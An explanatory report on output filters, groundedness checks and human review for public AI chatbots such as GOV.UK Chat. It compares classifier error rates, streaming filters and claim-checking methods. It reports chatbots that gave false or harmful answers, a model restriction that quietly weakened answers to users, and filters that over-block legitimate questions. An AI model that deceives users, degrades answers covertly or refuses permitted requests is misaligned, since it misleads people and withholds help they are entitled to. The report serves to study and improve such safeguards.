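# Output guardrails and human review for public AI tools

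## What can go wrong in an AI tool's output, and where it can be stopped

Output guardrails are checks and changes that an organisation applies to an AI tool's output before the public receives it. Some are short programs that search a text for card numbers or forbidden words. Others are AI models that grade the first model's answer. The need for guardrails is fairly new because older chatbots matched each question to a reply that staff had approved in advance. The large language models (LLMs) behind today's chatbots compose a new reply to every question, and nobody at the organisation has seen it before. Some organisations therefore also have a person read the output and decide whether to release it.

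### One question, from search to screen

A self-employed person opens an app and asks, "How do I apply for a UTR?" A UTR, or unique taxpayer reference, is the number that identifies someone's UK tax record. The question comes from DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the October 2025 record in which the UK's science and technology department described the government's public chatbot. The steps the chatbot takes to answer it are a fair guide to how public advice tools work.

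A program first checks the question for anything that looks like an email address, phone number or card number. If it finds one, it rejects the question and tells the user. A model then sorts the question by type, because a greeting, a request for personal advice and a question about published guidance need different replies.

The next step is retrieval, in which the tool searches about 100,000 pages of official guidance, cut into roughly 700,000 passages, for the passages closest in meaning to the question. An error can start here, before anything appears on the screen. If the search returns the page for limited companies, a self-employed user will get a clear, well-written answer that applies to limited companies instead.

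The model then receives the question and the passages, with an instruction to answer from the passages alone, and writes a draft. Another model call checks the draft against a list of rules. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* describes rules meant to keep out personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric, among other things; the checking model returns either an all-clear or the numbers of the rules that the draft broke. If the draft passes, the user sees it. If it fails, a tool can withhold it, replace it with a stock message, write a new one or hand the matter to a member of staff.

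Some services have a person check the answer at this point, but this one does not. In the record's section on human review, DSIT describes a check by the user, who sees links to the source pages and should compare the answer with them. According to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), automated monitoring flags possible problems for staff to look at, but this happens after the person with the tax question has read the answer and perhaps acted on it.

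An output guardrail acts on faults in a model's finished text, whatever caused them. It is easy to confuse with two other safeguards. Training a model to behave well changes what it tends to write, and screening users' questions keeps some requests from reaching the model.

Developers use all of these together because any one of them will sometimes fail. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this strategy defence in depth. *Output guardrails* (2024) records that the GOV.UK Chat team added its output check after testers trying to break an early version exposed problems that the team did not believe better instructions to the model would fix.

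### Three kinds of fault

An AI tool's output can have three kinds of fault: harmful or prohibited content, false statements, and disclosure of personal data. All three are among the five risks covered in IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from Singapore's media and technology regulator. The other two risks are not faults in a text. Bias in decisions usually shows only across many outputs, when a tool treats one group worse than another. Vulnerability to hostile prompts is a weakness that someone can use to cause any of the three faults.

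Harmful or prohibited content includes abuse, help with crimes, and anything else that the law or the organisation's policy rules out. Whether content is harmful depends largely on who is asking and where. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States shut down its chatbot, Tessa, after it gave weight-loss advice to people who had come for help with eating disorders. The same advice might have been unremarkable on a gym's website. The safeguard against harmful or prohibited content is an output filter, a guardrail that decides whether to pass an output, block it, replace it or send it to a person.

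False statements are harder to catch because their wording doesn't show that they are false. Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about the airline's discount for bereaved travellers, and a tribunal ordered the company to pay more than $600. The airline had argued that the correct information was elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal said a customer could not be expected to know which parts of the site to trust. New York's MyCity chatbot also misstated the city's own rules to businesses.

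Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* gives examples of such errors in general-purpose chatbots. The British fact-checking charity put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks, and its staff marked the answers to 22 of them by hand. Many were accurate, but others presented old information as current or gave the rules of one UK nation as if they applied in all four.

A filter for abuse or dangerous instructions would let all these answers through. A check against source texts is the appropriate safeguard. It measures groundedness, which is how well the texts given to the tool support an answer's statements. A fully grounded answer can still be wrong if the source text is out of date.

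An accurate, polite answer can still do harm if it shows personal data to the wrong person. In IMDA's example, a bank employee may properly see several clients' account balances through an internal chatbot, but the same reply from a public chatbot would be an immediate violation. Personal data can get into an answer because the model memorised it in training, the search retrieved it, or a user typed it in. The safeguards are scrubbing, which finds personal or confidential details and deletes or masks them, and pseudonymisation, which replaces them with stand-ins and keeps the key elsewhere. IMDA considers it most effective to catch such data before it reaches the tool. But some services cannot work without personal data, and people make mistakes when they clean databases, so the output still needs a check.

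A single output can go wrong in more than one way. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had served time in prison for bribery. A program that removes names from output would have deleted Hood's name but left the rest of the story. That would have protected him, but nobody would have learned that the tool was inventing convictions.

*Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots* (Stanley and Lettie, 2024), a report for the American research organisation MITRE, matches safeguards to the risks they might reduce. The researchers searched a public database of AI incidents, kept the 52 in which a chatbot's own output had done harm or could have, and sorted the risks into ten categories. They list automated output guardrails as a safeguard for all ten, but some of their matches rest on published evidence and others on their own judgement that a safeguard might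 reasonably help. They also caution that guardrails detect some kinds of bad content much better than others.

### Three routes to the public

How much checking is possible depends a good deal on how the output gets out.

An AI tool's output reaches users fastest when a chatbot answers them directly. America.gov, which the US government launched on 29 September 2026, draws on more than 29,000 official sources to answer questions about benefits and eligibility, according to The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026). Users of such a tool expect a reply in seconds. GOV.UK Chat's users found its average of 10.7 seconds too slow, according to daily.dev's *GOV.UK chatbot gets smarter but slower as LLMs improve*, a summary of a news report. Each extra check that runs before the answer appears adds to the wait. The chatbot can give an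 almost unlimited number of answers because no member of staff has to read them.

The operator of a direct chatbot can change later answers but cannot take back one that a user has already seen. On its first day, America.gov's chatbot replied that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome of the 2020 presidential election. A day later it declined to discuss past elections. By then a senator had already posted a screenshot of a first-day answer, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). Those answers were accurate, and it is unclear why the tool stopped giving them, but a wrong answer would have spread just as easily.

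When staff must approve each draft, an organisation can send only as much as they can read, however quickly the model writes. Letters to the public can work this way, and so does Caddy, an assistant for advisers at the British charity Citizens Advice. Reviewers can stop a mistake before the text is sent. If they miss one, it usually goes to a known recipient, so the organisation can send a correction, though the first letter may already have done harm. Stanley and Lettie treat the choice of review arrangement largely as a question of staffing: a project may be able to afford no reviewers, a few experts who verify answers afterwards, or a full workforce alongside the model. They add that reviewers working alongside the model may grow complacent or distracted.

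In a batch, the tool works through a whole body of material and the organisation publishes the result as a report or a dataset. In 2025 the Independent Water Commission, which was reviewing water regulation in England and Wales, received more than 50,000 responses to a call for evidence. A government tool named Consult sorted them into themes in about two hours, for £240, and experts needed 22 hours to check the results, according to National Technology's *Government reveals AI sped up decision to axe Ofwat*. If those 22 hours were all the staff time involved, the experts spent about a second and a half per response, so they cannot have reread everything. They also had a comparison of the tool's work with that of human reviewers on a sample of responses, which showed high agreement, according to the Independent Water Commission's *Interim Summary of Responses*.

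When a tool processes responses in a batch, no user is waiting for an answer, so there is time for checks that would be too slow for a chatbot. But a tool that misreads one theme may misread it in thousands of responses, and readers cannot see the error in the total. The publisher can correct a report but cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. A correction may be enough for a wrong percentage, but it is little use once someone's name has been published. The Independent Water Commission told people that it might publish the content of their responses but would leave out their names and private contact details. One overlooked signature at the end of a quoted response would irreversibly break that promise.

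### Review before release and review afterwards

In pre-release review, a person reads an output and must approve, edit or reject it before the public receives it. This is the strict sense of "human in the loop", a phrase that people also use for looser arrangements. In after-the-fact review, a person reads outputs that the public has already received, to find and correct faults.

When a chatbot answers users directly, people can review its replies only afterwards. The UK Government (2025), in its *Artificial Intelligence Playbook*, accepts that nobody can review a chatbot's replies in real time and asks departments to use other forms of human control: full testing before launch, regular checks of the live tool, and a way for users to report a problem and so prompt a human review. One compromise is CataractBot, a medical chatbot cited by Stanley and Lettie, which replies at once but marks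 the reply as unverified until an expert has looked at it. The patient gets a fast answer and an expert's opinion, but may believe the unverified reply in the meantime.

The timing of review matters most when a correction cannot undo the harm. On Stanley and Lettie's map, verification after delivery helps only with false information, bad advice and biased statements. A reviewer who works with the model before the answer goes out helps with nine of the ten categories, including leaks and abusive content. A correction can help someone who received the wrong tax deadline, if it arrives before the deadline, but it cannot undo the disclosure of someone's medical history to a stranger.

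### Measuring a check

Any check, human or automatic, can miss a fault or flag something harmless. Three measures describe how often these errors happen. Suppose a tool produces 1,000 answers, of which 50 are faulty, and an output filter examines them all.

| | Filter flags | Filter passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Acceptable answers | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

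Recall is the share of unacceptable items that a check flags (40 of 50, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable items that it flags (38 of 950, or 4%). Precision is the share of flagged items that are unacceptable (40 of 78, or about 51%).

Almost half of the filter's alarms are false, even though it wrongly flags only 4% of good answers, because good answers far outnumber bad ones. Precision falls further as faults become rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers were faulty, the same filter would catch 8 of them and wrongly flag about 40 good ones, so its precision would be about 17%.

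Recall alone is just as misleading, because a filter that blocks everything has a recall of 100%. IMDA warns that a tool may look safe merely because it refuses most requests. Many filters give each text a score and act when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more faults but also blocks more good answers.

Where to set the flagging threshold depends partly on what happens to flagged text. In a chatbot that answers the public directly, a false positive means that someone who asked a reasonable question gets no answer. When flagged text goes to a member of staff, a false positive takes a few minutes to read, but a reviewer who finds nothing wrong in five out of six flagged texts may not read the next one very closely.

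## Filters that block harmful or prohibited answers

An output filter applies a written policy to every answer that a tool produces. To build one, developers write the policy and collect examples of answers that follow it and answers that break it. They use these examples to train a classifier, a model that sorts items into groups, to score how likely each new answer is to break the policy. The tool acts on any answer that scores above a set threshold.

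### From a written policy to a decision

HaloGuard 2.0 is a filter that anyone can download, and its developers have published details of each step. Their paper, *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026), describes a policy with 46 parts and 2,940 subcategories. Under this policy, an answer on a harmful topic is not necessarily harmful. If a user asks how to commit arson, the tool may safely refuse or explain how investigators examine a fire. An answer that opens with a refusal and then gives instructions is still harmful.

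A policy can also set out what the tool is for. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter built for Uber's customer-facing assistants and reports tests of both kinds of policy on simulated messages to and from assistants for jobs such as banking and travel. With a list of forbidden purposes, the filter caught 87.2% of attacks but only 14.5% of harmless messages outside the assistant's job. With a refined list of permitted purposes, it caught 97.0% of attacks and 93.5% of the out-of-scope messages. Using both lists together raised the share of legitimate messages blocked from 3.6% to 8.2%. A list of permitted purposes probably suits a tool with a narrow job, such as answering tax questions, better than a general assistant, because nobody can list every legitimate question in advance.

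The classifier then needs labelled examples. HaloGuard's developers first trained it on 478,532 answers, each labelled safe or unsafe. They included many harmless answers about dangerous subjects so that the classifier would not learn to flag the subjects themselves.

Developers often use AI models to label texts because there are so many. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) used a panel of language models to label about 60,000 records for a filter that reviews logged conversations. On a sample of answers, the panel agreed with the majority of three human annotators 83% of the time. A classifier that copied the panel perfectly would therefore still differ from the human majority on about one answer in six.

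The Iris classifier gives each answer 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm in its policy. By default it flags the answer if any score reaches 0.5, but an operator who needs to limit false alarms can choose another threshold. Ovalle and colleagues used the lowest threshold that flagged no more than 5% of the safe answers in their own test set. At that threshold, Iris caught 93.2% of the harmful answers. The best of the seven other models they tested caught 65.7% under the same limit.

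The operator also decides what happens to a flagged answer. Blocking it leaves the user without an answer, so some companies replace it. Anthropic's Fable models usually pass a blocked request to a less capable model, though some requests get no answer, according to Anthropic's help page. A replacement can mislead users who don't know about it. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers and developers objected in June 2026 to a restriction that quietly weakened Claude Fable 5's answers to requests about advanced AI development. The model's cybersecurity and biology restrictions, by contrast, redirected users openly.

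### Word lists, small classifiers and language models as judges

The cheapest filter is a word list, which blocks any answer that contains a forbidden word or phrase. It adds almost no delay, and staff can see exactly why it blocked something. Because it ignores meaning, a list that includes "shoot" will block photography advice that uses the word, and any list will miss harmful answers that contain none of its words. *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, by Burt, Maietta and Posniewski, gives the examples of plausible but wrong medical advice and unintended discrimination. All three work for an AI governance vendor, but this limitation applies to any word list.

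A small classifier considers the words around a term, but it can still rely too much on vocabulary. Lenin and colleagues found that their filter flagged answers that used "coke" for the drink or told someone to "kill the lights". *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) tested a small model on 238 legitimate legal and compliance questions in Chinese, such as whether posting radical slogans on foreign platforms is a crime. The model wrongly flagged 85 questions (36%) without training on similar ones, and only one after training. Chen's filter checks users' questions rather than the answers, but good answers to these questions are likely to contain the same alarming words.

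The most flexible method is to give a general language model the policy and the answer and ask whether the answer complies, as GOV.UK Chat does. Staff can change what the filter blocks by rewriting the policy, without retraining the model. However, in Ovalle and colleagues' comparison, general-purpose models used about 5 to 14 times as much computing per item as the Iris classifier.

The delay depends on how much the judge writes. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports about 10 seconds per verdict for a judge that writes out its reasoning, against 68 milliseconds for ResponseGuard, Na's own small classifier. Uber's filter is also a language model, but it writes only "allow" or "block" and reuses its earlier processing of the policy text. In load tests, nine in ten calls finished within about 61 milliseconds.

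Uber's engineers had to weigh blocking legitimate queries against letting hostile ones through. The fastest model they tried approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate queries. The one they adopted approved at least 99%, but it let through 15% of hostile test queries, more than any other candidate.

Making a judge more cautious about raising alarms is also hard. In Na's test, 99.8% of the reasoning judge's scores were practically 0 or 1. Its false alarms and correct alarms therefore had nearly the same score, so raising the threshold does little to separate them. When Na limited false positives to 1%, the judge kept only about a tenth of its recall. Ovalle and colleagues saw the same pattern with other models. The judge that had come closest to Iris on harmful answers caught only 48.3% of them under the 5% limit on false positives. Both papers promote a small classifier, so independent tests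 would help.

| Method | Cost and delay | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | Almost none | Blocks innocent uses of a word and misses harm in ordinary language |
| Small classifier | Tens of milliseconds, plus the work of labelling examples | Flags harmless answers on sensitive subjects, especially ones unlike its training examples |
| Language model as judge | From under 0.1 seconds to about 10 seconds, with several times the computing | Loses much of its recall at a low false-positive rate; results vary with the model and the wording of the policy |

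Operators can combine methods by running a simple check on every exchange and a second check, which needs more computing power, only on exchanges that look suspicious. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, describes such a design. The first stage flags about 5.5% of exchanges for the second, according to an article from United Nations University. The whole system refused 0.05% of live traffic. An earlier version had refused 0.38% and added 23% to computing costs.

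### Why streaming makes filtering harder

Many chatbots stream their answers, so users see the text while the model is still writing it. If a filter needs the whole answer, the operator must either make users wait for the check to finish or show them text before the filter has reached a decision (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, *Predict, Don't React*, 2026). The GOV.UK Chat team has faced the same dilemma.

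Checking fragments of an answer as they appear creates a different problem, because an unfinished sentence often has no clear meaning. An answer that begins "To make this compound, you would first need" might continue with a dangerous recipe or with "a licence". A filter that stops at that point will cut off many harmless answers, but if it waits for more evidence, the user may see the recipe.

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks an answer one sentence or part of a sentence at a time. It holds back each new chunk, checks it together with everything before it, and shows it to the user only if it passes. Meanwhile, the model writes the next chunk. A check takes 36 milliseconds on average, usually less than the model needs to write another chunk, so the user waits only for the last check. Pausing the model for every check would add 576 milliseconds to an average answer of 16 chunks.

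Yu and colleagues tested SentGuard on five standard test sets. It caught 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of harmless ones. This false-positive rate ranged from about 4.5% to 15.2% across the test sets. Repeated checking probably accounts for some of the false positives, because the filter checks an average answer 16 times and a single flag is enough to count a harmless answer as a false positive. If each check had an independent 0.5% chance of a false positive, the filter would flag about 7.7% of harmless answers.

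HaloGuard 2.0 checks even more often, scoring the answer after every token (the word or piece of a word that a model writes at each step). It stops the answer if one score reaches 0.975 or two in a row reach 0.70. The user will already have seen any harmful text that came before the stop. Lenin and colleagues advise operators who cannot accept this to hold back a short stretch of text. On six benchmarks with 12,347 answers, the filter missed 19.5% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 14.3% of harmless ones. It did worse on some benchmarks, missing 30.1% of the harmful answers in one and flagging 27.0% of the harmless ones in another.

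An early version of the HaloGuard filter learned to base its decisions mostly on the question rather than the answer. The developers discovered this by testing it on 332 pairs of answers. Each pair had a safe answer and one that turned harmful partway through, both to the same question. The filter stopped only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs. It treated both answers the same in the rest, stopping both in 45.8% of pairs and neither in 40.4%. A filter that misread answers would sometimes stop only the safe one, but this one never did.

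The cause was the training examples. About 98% of the harmful ones were harmful from the first word, so the classifier could do well without using the rest of the answer. Lenin and colleagues then trained a copy on 106,043 new answers, in which each safe answer had a harmful counterpart, and averaged it with the original. False positives fell by 38%. Averaging was a compromise. In an earlier round of this work, the retrained copy alone was much better at catching harm that began partway through an answer, but it did worse on the benchmarks overall.

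In ResponseGuard's streaming test, Na ran the classifier after each sentence and stopped the answer as soon as the score reached 0.5. This interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished and withheld 87.7% of the harmful text. It also interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers, which would be too many for a public advice service. Na chose the threshold to stop harm early and suggests a stricter limit on false positives for real use.

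Kavumba and colleagues trained a filter called StreamGuard to predict harm in an answer before it appears. To produce the training data, they had other models complete each unfinished answer several times and scored how harmful the results were. The largest version stopped 92.6% of harmful answers by the end of the sentence in which the harm began, and missed 4.9%. It wrongly flagged 4.5% of harmless answers in a benchmark full of words that also appear in dangerous requests. But in 91% of the harmful test answers, the harm began in the first sentence, so the test is a poor guide to how the filter handles answers that become harmful only after several paragraphs.

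### Why most alarms are false when harm is rare

Harmful answers are common in these benchmarks, making up about half of HaloGuard's test cases. They should be far rarer in a public advice tool, so a filter's precision would be lower there.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers a day, of which 100 are harmful. A filter with SentGuard's error rates would catch about 90 of the harmful answers. It would also flag 7.41% of the 99,900 harmless ones, or about 7,400, so only about 1.2% of the answers it flagged would be harmful. If the tool blocked every flagged answer, it would withhold about 7,400 harmless answers a day. If it sent the flagged answers to staff who spent a minute on each, the review would take about 125 hours a day.

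| | False-positive rate of 7.41% | False-positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers caught, out of 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless answers flagged, out of 99,900 | 7,400 | 100 |
| Precision | 1.2% | 47% |

The second column assumes that recall stays the same, though a higher threshold would lower it.

*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula. If p is the share of answers that are harmful, then:

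precision = (p × recall) ÷ (p × recall + (1 − p) × false-positive rate)

When harm is rare, at least half of a filter's alarms are correct only if its false-positive rate is no higher than about p × recall, where p is the share of cases that are harmful. In this example, that limit is 0.09%. HaloGuard's precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 84.1% on its benchmarks, but with the same error rates it would be about 0.6% in this example.

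Some systems have very low false alarm rates. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that its system refused 0.05% of live traffic. That figure includes correct refusals, so the share refused by mistake can't be higher. Pal and colleagues report that Uber's filter wrongly blocks less than 1% of legitimate messages in live use. A 1% rate would still mean about 1,000 false alarms a day for the chatbot in the example.

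Showing that a filter has a low false-positive rate requires a large test. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, audited a commercial filter for users' messages in a study commissioned by an IT company. In the payment-fraud test, the filter flagged none of the roughly 115 harmless English messages, but with so few messages, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 3.2%. If 1% of real messages were fraudulent, as few as one alarm in five might be correct. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs several thousand harmless answers with no false alarms.

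A filter may do better or worse in live traffic than on benchmarks. It may do better on everyday questions because test sets often include harmless texts chosen for their resemblance to harmful ones. In Tuzhykov's audit of one filter, all the false alarms fell on messages that shared a topic or wording with harmful ones. A filter may do worse on text unlike anything in its tests. The same filter caught 93.6% of the harmful messages written by one AI model and 67.9% of those written by another, though the second model wrote only 28. Benchmarks also contain mistakes. Lenin and colleagues examined 3,107 apparent errors by a version of HaloGuard and traced 19.4% to wrong labels.

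Ovalle and colleagues advise operators to choose a threshold using a labelled sample of their own conversations. Uber first runs each new policy in "shadow mode", in which the filter records decisions without acting on them. Pal and colleagues warn that the share of messages a filter blocks is not an error rate. To learn the error rate, someone has to check a sample of the filter's decisions for mistakes.

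False alarms also affect some users much more than others. Filters rarely block a question about rubbish collection by mistake. They are more likely to block a nurse asking about overdose thresholds or a person asking whether something they did was a crime, and these users may need the answer more than most.

Reducing this over-blocking is difficult. HaloGuard's developers tried relabelling 19,033 borderline answers as safe. This halved the false-positive rate, but recall fell by 17 percentage points because the classifier began to treat whole subjects as safe. The developers therefore later paired every safe answer with a similar harmful one.

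### What a filter cannot judge from one answer

Whether a text is harmful can depend on who is speaking and why. Tuzhykov's audit tested a filter on messages from people committing fraud or bullying and from third parties reporting it. The filter caught 95.1% of the first group but only 63.6% of the reports, though these also required action. It had no information about the setting of the messages. It did better with warnings and educational texts, flagging none of the 133.

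A filter usually has little information about the user's situation. The chatbot Tessa gave weight-loss advice to people with eating disorders, and that advice could easily pass a general filter because nothing in it shows who will read it. An operator can write a stricter policy for a service with vulnerable users, but only for dangers that someone has thought of. Discrimination is even harder to detect in a single answer. A letter that refuses a request may look reasonable until someone compares it with the letters other applicants received.

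Harm can also build up over several harmless-looking answers. Someone with an eating disorder might ask how many calories a meal contains, then how much exercise would burn them off, then how long people can safely fast. Some filters, including Iris, take earlier messages into account, but HaloGuard's developers and Uber's both list checks on whole conversations as future work. Filters in general also seem to do worse on longer exchanges. The one Tuzhykov audited caught 92.7% of harmful single messages but 87.7% of harmful conversations, and its false-positive rate was three times as high for conversations.

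### The case for filters

A filter can be useful even if nearly all its alarms are false. In the example above, a reviewer who read only flagged answers would find one harmful answer in about 83, compared with one in 1,000 for a reviewer who picked answers at random. If the tool blocked flagged answers automatically, about 10 harmful answers a day would reach the public instead of 100.

Filters can also be very accurate on blatant material. On HarmBench, a benchmark of responses to clearly harmful requests, HaloGuard caught 93% of the harmful answers and flagged none of the harmless ones. Burt and colleagues think organisations rely on filters too much, but they accept the practical advantages. Developers can add or update a filter without retraining the main model, and can use the same one for several tools. People who try to evade a filter sometimes succeed, so its results on ordinary text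 may overstate how well it protects against them.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on the harm the filter prevents. Anthropic accepted many false alarms on legitimate biology questions to Fable 5 because it thought misuse of the model in biology could be catastrophic. A council has much less reason to block thousands of good answers to stop an occasional rude one. If a filter scores each category of harm separately, as Iris does, the operator can set a low threshold for the most serious categories and a higher one for the rest.

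## Checks for false or unsupported answers

New York City's MyCity chatbot answered that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, which is illegal. A filter for harmful content would probably have passed this answer because it looked like an ordinary reply to a business question. The correct answer would have had the same subject and tone, with "cannot" in place of "can."

Even a model that has the right guidance may not keep to it, so a groundedness check compares the answer with the tool's source texts. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard that measures how often models add unsupported claims when they summarise a document. The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had error rates of 6.5% to 19.2%. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%, so newer models don't always keep closer to their sources.

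### Checking an answer claim by claim

A groundedness check begins by splitting the draft answer into separate claims, because one paragraph can contain three true statements and a false one. Each claim has to make sense on its own. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, give the example "This is not considered overpopulation", which nobody can check without knowing what "this" is. They collected statements from 14 public test sets, and a screening model rejected about 42% of them as ambiguous or unverifiable.

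The next step is to find the passage that should support each claim, either one that the model cited or the closest match from a new search. Another model then checks whether the passage supports the claim. A claim fails if the passage contradicts it or doesn't mention it.

If every claim has support, the tool sends the answer unchanged. If a minor detail lacks support, the tool can cut it. If the sources settle only part of the question, the tool can give a partial answer and point out what is missing. If the main point has no support, the tool should decline to answer and direct the user to a page or person that can help.

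In May 2026, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which explains tax to people on low incomes in the UK, asked GOV.UK Chat about the winter fuel payment, a benefit that helps older people with heating costs. The question was whether someone with a pension of £33,000 must give the payment back. According to LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), the answer depends on whether the person's total taxable income is over £35,000.

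Suppose a model drafts this reply, which makes four claims: "No, you can keep it. You only have to give it back if your total taxable income is over £35,000, and yours is £33,000. The tax office will write to confirm this."

| Claim | Evidence | Action |
|---|---|---|
| People repay only if their total taxable income is over £35,000 | The guidance supports it | Keep |
| This person's total income is £33,000 | The person mentioned only a pension | Rewrite, or ask about other income |
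| This person can keep the payment | True only if the pension is their whole income | Make it conditional |
| The tax office will write to confirm | None in the passage | Cut |

The corrected reply is a partial answer. It tells the person that their pension alone is below the limit, but that any other taxable income counts towards it.

### How often these checks are wrong

LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark for groundedness checks, has a test set of 29,320 claims, each paired with a document and a human verdict on whether the document supports it. The benchmark scores systems on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a system accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. Random guessing would score 50%. In mid-November 2026, the model nimble-v4-max and GauntletScore, which Hobbs and Hinson's own company makes, were tied for the best score, at about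 79.5%.

GauntletScore combines the judgements of three AI models. Two of them, tested alone, accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. If a chatbot made 1,000 claims, 100 of them unsupported, a check with these error rates would catch 67 of the unsupported claims and miss 33. It would also reject 99 of the 900 supported claims, so most of the claims it rejected would be supported. Removing the rejected claims would still reduce the share of unsupported claims the public read from 10% to about 4%.

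False alarms add up in longer answers. If a check wrongly rejects 11% of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject at least one claim in 44% of answers that make five supported claims. Cutting, rewriting or rechecking the failed claim makes more sense than withholding the whole answer.

GauntletScore includes such a second look. When its two faster models were both highly confident that a claim had support, they were right 98.7% of the time, but only a fifth of the claims met this condition. GauntletScore sent the rest to a slower, more expensive third model. It also counts evidence against a claim only if two models agree. On a sample of 2,992 claims, GauntletScore wrongly rejected fewer supported claims than the third model did alone, but it also caught fewer unsupported ones.

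Performance varies with the kind of text. GauntletScore reached 90.6% on one of the benchmark's 11 datasets but only 60.0% on ExpertQA, which contains specialists' questions and detailed answers to them. None of the six leading models that Hobbs and Hinson list for comparison scored above 61% on ExpertQA. Advice on tax and benefits may be closer to ExpertQA than to the easier datasets, so an organisation should test a check on its own tool's answers before relying on it.

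Some of these errors come from faults in the benchmark. Seo and colleagues examined 1,749 examples, most of them from the same 11 datasets, and found that 6.7% had the wrong label and 9.1% were open to more than one reading. After they corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, the top score among models given instructions but no worked examples rose from 76.0 to 86.0 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall. A live service can't remove its ambiguous cases, so the higher score probably overstates how well the models would perform there. A small specialised checker in the same study did much worse than the best model on claims that required combining several facts, as questions about eligibility often do.

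### When a supported answer is still wrong

A groundedness check can't detect errors in the source. If the government changed the £35,000 limit and nobody updated the page, an answer with the old figure would pass. *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (Government Digital Service, 2025) warns departments that the chatbot can only be as good as the content they publish.

The source can also be incomplete, perhaps because the search missed the page that contains an exception. The check also can't find a condition that the draft leaves out, because it starts from the claims in the draft. When the consumer organisation Which? asked GOV.UK Chat about tax on rental income, the answer correctly described a £1,000 tax-free allowance but did not mention that landlords must choose between this allowance and deducting their actual expenses. To find such omissions, a check has to list the conditions in the source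 and look for each one in the answer. GOV.UK Chat's developers measure completeness separately from groundedness, possibly for this reason.

An answer based on complete, current guidance can still be wrong for the person who asked. GOV.UK Chat's reply to the pension question began with a firm "No", then suggested checking the threshold and linked to the correct guidance. LITRG worried that people would stop after the first line. Someone with a £33,000 pension and £3,000 of other taxable income who stopped there would get the wrong answer.

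Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service*, an essay by an advisory firm, describes a similar problem in a test by The Times. The newspaper asked about a parent whose income was about to rise from £99,000 to £100,000. GOV.UK Chat reportedly replied that the parent would still qualify for tax-free childcare because no upper limit affected them at that level. There is a limit, which applies when expected "adjusted net income" goes over £100,000. That figure can differ from salary, so the tool needed more information before it could answer.

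When a question lacks a detail needed to answer it, often only the user can supply that detail. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, tested general-purpose models on more than 22,000 questions about UK government services. One model gave a small charity the standard deadline for a Self Assessment tax return when it should first have asked about the charity's legal form, which determines which return is due and when. A groundedness check could find that deadline in official guidance and pass the answer.

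### GOV.UK Chat, from prototype to launch

Much of GOV.UK Chat's protection against false answers acts before the model writes anything. The tool draws only on guidance published on part of GOV.UK. A program uses each document's metadata, such as its type, to remove whole documents that are likely to contain personal data. DSIT reports that this reduces more than 700,000 pages to about 100,000. The search then gives extra weight to current and authoritative pages.

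Guardrails act before and after the model writes an answer. The earlier ones check the question for personal data and for attempts to trick the tool into an inappropriate reply. The team counted 508 such attempts in its pilots, and none succeeded. After the model drafts an answer, another model call checks it against all the rules at once. According to *Output guardrails*, the team chose a single call in 2024 because separate calls for each rule would have been slower and more expensive, though easier to understand.

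The rules for the draft also cover language, tone and quality. DSIT lists groundedness among the measures the team uses to evaluate the tool, with AI models grading its answers to test questions. These tests show how often the tool goes wrong but can't stop a particular wrong answer from reaching a user.

The team built its first prototype in July 2023 and later ran two public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a web version. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the GOV.UK app over four weeks. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%.

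Subject experts and automated tools assessed the answers, and an answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Many of the answers that failed covered only part of the question, so the 90% figure doesn't mean that one answer in ten was false. It also doesn't show how serious the failures were. An omission about a visa deadline, for example, could do much more harm than one about passport photos.

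The tool gives a partial answer when the guidance covers only part of a question, and declines when the question is outside its scope. In the web pilot, it also failed to answer some reasonable questions because of how people had phrased them. The team then enabled it to ask for clarification, and it now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the accuracy figure applies to those answers, about 79 of every 100 such questions get an accurate answer, 9 get one that falls short and 12 get none.

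Declining to answer can also be a mistake. Which? asked several times how to reduce inheritance tax and never got an answer. One attempt produced a message that the draft answer had not met the chatbot's content guidelines, possibly because it was unclear, misleading or too close to professional advice. Blocking the draft may have prevented a bad answer, but Which? did not get even a partial reply to a common question, although GOV.UK has relevant guidance.

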